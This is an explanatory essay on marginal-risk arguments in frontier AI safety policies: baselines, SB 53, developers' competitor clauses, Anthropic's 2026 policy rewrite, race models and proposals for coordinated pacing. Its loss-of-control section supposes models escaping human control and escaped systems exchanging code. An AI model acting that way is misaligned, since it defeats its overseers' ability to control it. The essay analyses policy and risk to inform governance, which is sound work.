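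A company can reasonably worry that a static baseline would make it fall behind, but that doesn't make a moving baseline any safer. The worry is a better argument for applying the same baseline to every developer. The forum suggests that companies could commit to safety standards at least as strict as the industry's at the time. That would stop a company from being less strict than its rivals, but the commitment would weaken whenever the rivals' standards did.

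*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new language model with existing ones can be valuable when assessing a single release. But it warns that such comparisons could let total risk grow exponentially, and it rejects basing decisions to release open models on comparisons with earlier open models. If each new model were allowed to add only a fixed amount of risk, total risk would grow more slowly, but it could still eventually exceed any limit.

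A pre-AI baseline avoids this but becomes harder to measure as AI spreads. In 2025, Hong and colleagues could find people willing to work without AI for eight weeks and could block the AI tools they knew about. Before long, most students will have learned biology partly from chatbots, and many of the websites a control group can still use will contain AI-written text. A developer might then have to rely on old trials, even though people and equipment have changed since.

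A company can use both figures. In the example, it could publish all three success rates, 2, 7 and 8 per cent, so readers can calculate both differences. It could use the one-point difference to judge what withholding the model would achieve, and the six-point difference to decide when the total had gone too far. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes a similar recommendation, that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total before it becomes unacceptable.

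### Information available elsewhere in California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) includes a comparison of this kind. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information a model provides if the public can get that information in a substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on a wide range of data, like those behind chatbots.

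Information from a model does not count towards catastrophic risk if it is also in a textbook or on a public website, but it does count if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot or an open model. For information, the law therefore uses a pre-AI baseline, but one that changes as libraries and websites do instead of staying fixed at 2023.

Leaving other models out of the baseline removes the main cause of drift. If the baseline risk without AI is 2 per cent and a developer allows its models to add at most six points, the limit stays at 8 per cent however many models other companies release. A model that raises the risk to 9 per cent fails even if every competitor already offers one that raises it to 8. Under a post-AI rule with a margin of one point, the same model would pass, and the next could raise the risk to 10 per cent. The six-point limit is an illustration, because the Act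 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks but does not itself set a maximum.

The exclusion has a gap. If somebody gets a model to produce dangerous instructions and posts them on a public website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model. Other developers could then treat the instructions as already available, so AI would still have changed the baseline.

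The rule also covers only information, and attackers often fail for reasons other than a lack of access to information. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the control group could use the whole internet except AI, and more than nine in ten of them still failed to complete the core tasks. A model that can explain from a photograph why an experiment failed gives help that no website offers in the same form, even if every fact in its answer is public. A developer could not easily rely on the exclusion for that kind of help.

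A developer might still bring other models into the comparison through the Act's definition of a catastrophic risk as one to which the model would "materially contribute", because the Act does not specify a baseline for that contribution. In the example, a company could argue that one extra percentage point is not material when attackers can already reach 7 per cent with competitors' models.

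## The argument that competitors create the risk anyway

Some developers have written a version of this argument into their safety policies. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, people who want to misuse AI can use that model instead. A developer that relaxes its safeguards then adds little to the total risk, while keeping them would put it at a disadvantage without making the world much safer.

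By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models when discussing marginal risk, though only Anthropic and OpenAI explained why. Similar reasoning sometimes appears in virus research, where one more laboratory working with a virus may add little risk if several already do, but those laboratories work under strict regulation.

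### What the clauses allow

| Policy | What a rival must have done | What the developer may then do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Passed a capability threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, posing a serious risk to the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and argue for US regulation |
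| OpenAI, April 2025 | Developed or released a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards for that kind of risk | Confirm the facts rigorously, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Made a similarly capable model publicly available with weaker security | Adjust its recommended level of security | None attached to the clause |

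Anthropic put its clause in a footnote, where it reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Its original 2023 policy allowed such a step only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of the three. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It dropped that sentence in September but kept the one about protecting model weights from theft.

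The argument is strongest for security, because a thief gains little by stealing a model's weights when equally good ones are free to download. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice appears to allow this comparison with open models for security but is less clear about other safeguards.

Williams and colleagues mention no case in which a developer had used its clause about competitors. OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause. Anthropic removed its clause in February 2026 when it rewrote its whole policy.

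### Anthropic's promise about absolute risk

Until then, Anthropic had followed an absolute standard, with a relative exception in a footnote. It had promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". If the safeguards weren't ready in time, it would use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would replace the model with a weaker one or delete the weights, and it would pause training comparable models until its security was good enough.

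Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced version 3 of the policy. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly and were putting competitiveness first. And some of the safeguards it had planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve; RAND, for example, had described its own highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

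The July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic describes the earlier policy as a promise to keep absolute risk acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description omits a footnote in the earlier policy which, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, made every commitment conditional in principle.

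Anthropic now reports the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and has promised to acknowledge a significant risk even when its own share is small. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and justifies going ahead partly by its small share, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

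Normally, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve these reports. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, must also approve them.

These rules make it harder to use the argument quietly. But they don't set a level of risk at which the board or the trust has to refuse, so a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe would go through the same procedure as a 50 per cent risk. Anthropic also defines marginal risk analysis in terms of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but part of the dispute is whether those risks are unavoidable.

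Three other commitments depend on what competitors do. In these commitments, a "highly capable" model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
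| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that its risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic has firmly committed to delay only in the two situations where it would lose least by delaying. It has made no such commitment for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation it rewrote the policy to prepare for. In April 2026, it clarified that it might also pause in other circumstances. Under the current text, it would "strongly consider" doing so but is not committed to it.

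Williams and Freund identify a less obvious change in Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. For its more ambitious safeguards, it now starts lower and promises to go higher only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Companies know little about one another's safeguards, and when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, the new policy lets it do less, whereas the old one kept the strict requirement in place.

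### Karnofsky's defence and GovAI's verdict

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defended it in February 2026. He accepted that Anthropic had given the impression of a binding promise to pause unilaterally, but said he had never thought such a promise wise. By his account, the old policy called for defences against state-backed attackers once models reached certain levels of ability, which Anthropic's leaders thought could well happen within two years. He saw no way to build those defences in time without pausing, possibly for years, while less cautious companies treated the pause as an opportunity.

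Karnofsky also argued that a pause might not work as a warning. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened its safeguards against biological misuse because it could no longer show that the risk was low, but nine months later it still could not show that the risk was high. A company that paused on such inconclusive evidence might look alarmist and make later warnings less credible. He did not rule out pausing alone in the future, but did not want to commit to it in advance.

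Karnofsky's best argument is that an automatic requirement to stop work discourages honesty. If a company must stop when it finds that a model has crossed a threshold, its staff are under great pressure to find that the model hasn't. Karnofsky said he had felt that pressure, though he didn't think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Removing the requirement should make the reports more candid. But then somebody else has to act when a report shows a high risk, and Karnofsky agreed that safety could not be left to the companies.

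Williams and Freund, both of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had mixed views. They thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that a worrying report would attract less attention than a pause. They also thought that other companies might weaken their own policies without adding comparable reports. In their view, Anthropic would still largely judge its own work, and if it faced a collective action problem, its own reasoning implied that it should push harder for regulation.

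On balance, though, they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't keep. If Anthropic had retained the promise and later relied on the footnote, it would have had a reason to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards.

This is a good defence of changing the policy, but it doesn't show that the resulting risk is acceptable. Even if a company is right that it won't keep a promise, what it is about to do may still be too dangerous.

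### Can every attacker switch to the weaker model?

To use the competitor argument, a company has to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish these things reliably. Anthropic was still unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold when it released the model. Rivals keep some of their safeguards secret, and their public claims may exaggerate what their models can do. If a company is 80 per cent sure of each of the three claims and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 51 per cent.

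Even with perfect information, the argument works for misuse only if attackers know about the weaker model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues list these three conditions without claiming that the list is complete.

Suppose 100 groups want help with an attack. Sixty of them know about a rival's unguarded model and can run it. The other 40 know only a famous chatbot, whose safeguards stop 36 of them, so 64 groups get help in total. If the chatbot's developer removes its safeguards because the unguarded model already exists, all 100 groups get help. Switching to an open model can be hard in practice because running one may require expensive hardware or technical skill.

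Williams and colleagues consider the third condition the least likely to hold, citing *Adversaries can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024). Two models with similar overall ability can have different strengths. Suppose an attack has two difficult steps. One model succeeds 80 per cent of the time at the first step and 20 per cent at the second, and the other model has the opposite success rates. An attacker with either model alone completes both steps 16 per cent of the time. Access to both models raises that to 64 per cent, because the attacker can use the better one for each step, so the second model quadruples the success rate even though it is no more capable overall than the first.

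If all three conditions hold, the argument is correct for that kind of misuse, because a second unguarded model adds no risk when every attacker can already get the same help from the first.

### Accidents and loss of control

The argument fails for accidents, because the people harmed are usually ordinary users who have no reason to seek out the weakest safeguards. Imagine two chatbots with 100 million users each. Good safeguards keep serious harm, such as encouragement of suicide or dangerous medical advice, to two cases per million users a year, and without them there are ten. One company has good safeguards and the other has none:

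100 × 2 + 100 × 10 = 1,200 cases a year

If the first company removes its safeguards, the total rises to 2,000. The competitor's carelessness does not make the first company's users any safer, so it is not a reason for the company to stop protecting them.

Loss of control is similar, since each additional system is another chance for something to go wrong. If one poorly controlled model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2 per cent. Williams and colleagues add that escaped systems might interact, for example by exchanging code, which could make them more dangerous together than the sum of their separate risks.

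### When every developer's share is small

The table shows how total risk grows with the number of developers in two simple models. In the first, each developer independently adds a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. In the second, each has an 80 per cent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system determines the outcome, and it has a 10 per cent chance of being safe enough. With n developers, the total risks are

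1 − 0.99ⁿ and 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

| Developers | 1% each: total risk | Added by the last developer | Race: total risk | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00 points | 72.00% | 72.00 points |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.99 points | 86.40% | 14.40 points |
| 3 | 2.97% | 0.98 points | 89.28% | 2.88 points |
| 6 | 5.85% | 0.95 points | 89.99% | 0.02 points |

In the first model, every developer passes a test that allows it to add at most one percentage point of risk, but the sixth developer brings the total above 5 per cent.

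A marginal test does worse in the race. The third developer raises the risk from 86.4 to 89.28 per cent. Once all three are in the race, each can truthfully claim that its withdrawal would lower the risk by only 2.88 percentage points. Those three reductions add up to less than nine points, but the risk would fall by about 89 points if all three withdrew. The companies' separate calculations leave out almost all of the danger because each company assumes the other two will stay in the race.

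Both models assume that the developers' chances of disaster are independent. But developers use similar methods, so a flaw in one company's training may be present in every company's. If a shared flaw were the only danger and had a 1 per cent chance of existing, six developers would create a 1 per cent risk instead of 5.85 per cent. The last five would add no risk, although stopping all six would remove the whole risk.

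### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic argues that it should stay in the race because a careful developer's participation makes the world safer. It argues that if the careful company stops, the developers with the weakest safeguards will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research. This is different from claiming that its participation adds little risk.

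Whether this is true depends on how rivals respond. Suppose a careful and a careless company are equally likely to build a very powerful system first. The careful one would have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the careless one 10 per cent. If both continue, the total risk is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%

Suppose a careful and a careless company are equally likely to win a race, and the risk is 1 per cent if the careful one wins and 10 per cent if the careless one does. If the careful company stops, the careless one wins, and the total risk rises from 5.5 to 10 per cent. But if competition leads the careless company to cut corners, so that its risk rises to 20 per cent, the total with both in the race is 10.5 per cent, and the careful company reduces the risk by leaving. The two options are equal when competition raises the careless company's risk to 19 per cent.

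In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says he believes that a leading company can start a "Race to the Top", in which other developers copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic then draws others into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He considers even the best current practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think better practices justify the faster race to superintelligence, especially as Amodei concedes that a company can influence others without being in the lead.

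The argument for staying in the race also doesn't justify weaker safeguards on a product. A company can keep up with its rivals' research and still block requests for help with biological weapons. Some safeguards are expensive or slow, but each has to be judged separately. A company is much more likely to lose its lead by pausing for a year than by adding a filter.

### The worst actor sets the standard

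Suppose five companies have safeguards that stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and a sixth has safeguards that stop 50 per cent. A rule that only requires each company to be more protective than the sixth would let the five drop to 51 per cent. If they did, the share of dangerous requests that gets past their safeguards would rise from 1 per cent to 49 per cent.

OpenAI intended its "more protective" condition to prevent such a race to the bottom, but the condition isn't enough on its own, because a company can meet it by being slightly more protective than its worst competitor. The requirement not to meaningfully increase overall risk is the more important protection, but OpenAI itself judges whether it meets that requirement. Competitive pressure can bias that judgement, as Williams and colleagues warn.

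Defenders of the clauses can reply, sometimes correctly, that expensive safeguards on one model may achieve very little once another dangerous model is freely available. But developers who adopt the clauses in advance also signal to their rivals that they may respond to carelessness by becoming careless themselves, which can help create the situation the clauses were written for.

Williams and colleagues use an example from asbestos law to show that a small marginal contribution does not remove responsibility. A worker has worked at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. None of the companies protected the worker. Each can correctly say that its own precautions would not have prevented the cancer, since four exposures would have remained. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every company liable. Otherwise, all five could escape responsibility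 for a death they caused together, as Alice could for the theft that Eve would have committed anyway.

The example supports a rule for all five companies, though it doesn't prove that one company's precautions would have saved the worker. If every mine owner expects to be held liable for failing to protect workers, every owner has a reason to protect them, including those whose precautions would be useless if nobody else took any. An AI developer that introduces a safeguard and later removes it because of a competitor may be in an even weaker legal position, because it can hardly claim it didn't foresee the danger.

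### The proposals of 2026 for slowing down together

If developers are right that none of them can reasonably slow down alone, the obvious remedy is a limit that applies to all of them. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

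In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

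The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* says Altman later presented three proposals under discussion in the industry to employees, and stresses that getting every developer to agree would be hard.

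Six companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

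Both companies published more detailed ideas on 30 November. In his second essay, Amodei outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

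The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days fits Anthropic's claim that a company can accept a stricter rule if its competitors must follow it too. Amodei would also keep companies' existing legal liability, so a developer that failed to take reasonable care could still be liable even if it complied with the new law.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as human abilities and confidence in safety grow, so this is partly a relative standard with people as its baseline. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company has not specified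 the threshold or the evidence needed to pass. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, which put it at some competitive disadvantage.

Two leading developers have slowed down without waiting for an agreement, which weakens the claim that a company can't slow down alone. But a company can survive a delay of some weeks much more easily than the pause of several years that Karnofsky feared.

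At the beginning of December 2026, none of these proposals bound all developers to a common limit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. In a newsletter on the same article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he discusses Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. He argues that those supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who can publish a critical report but can't stop a release has much less power.

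A law like the one Amodei outlines could bind every developer within its reach. A waiting period that applied to all of them would also remove the excuse that a competitor had moved faster, because one company's carelessness would not shorten anyone's wait. But a model with a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe would be just as dangerous after a 90-day wait unless its developer had used the time to make it safer.

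A limit on total risk would have to be divided among developers. To keep the combined risk from six independent developers below 5 per cent, a regulator could allow each of them about 0.85 per cent. If a seventh joined, each share would fall to about 0.73 per cent, so the first six would have to become safer. By contrast, the clauses of 2024 and 2025 could have allowed the six to relax their safety standards if the newcomer was careless.
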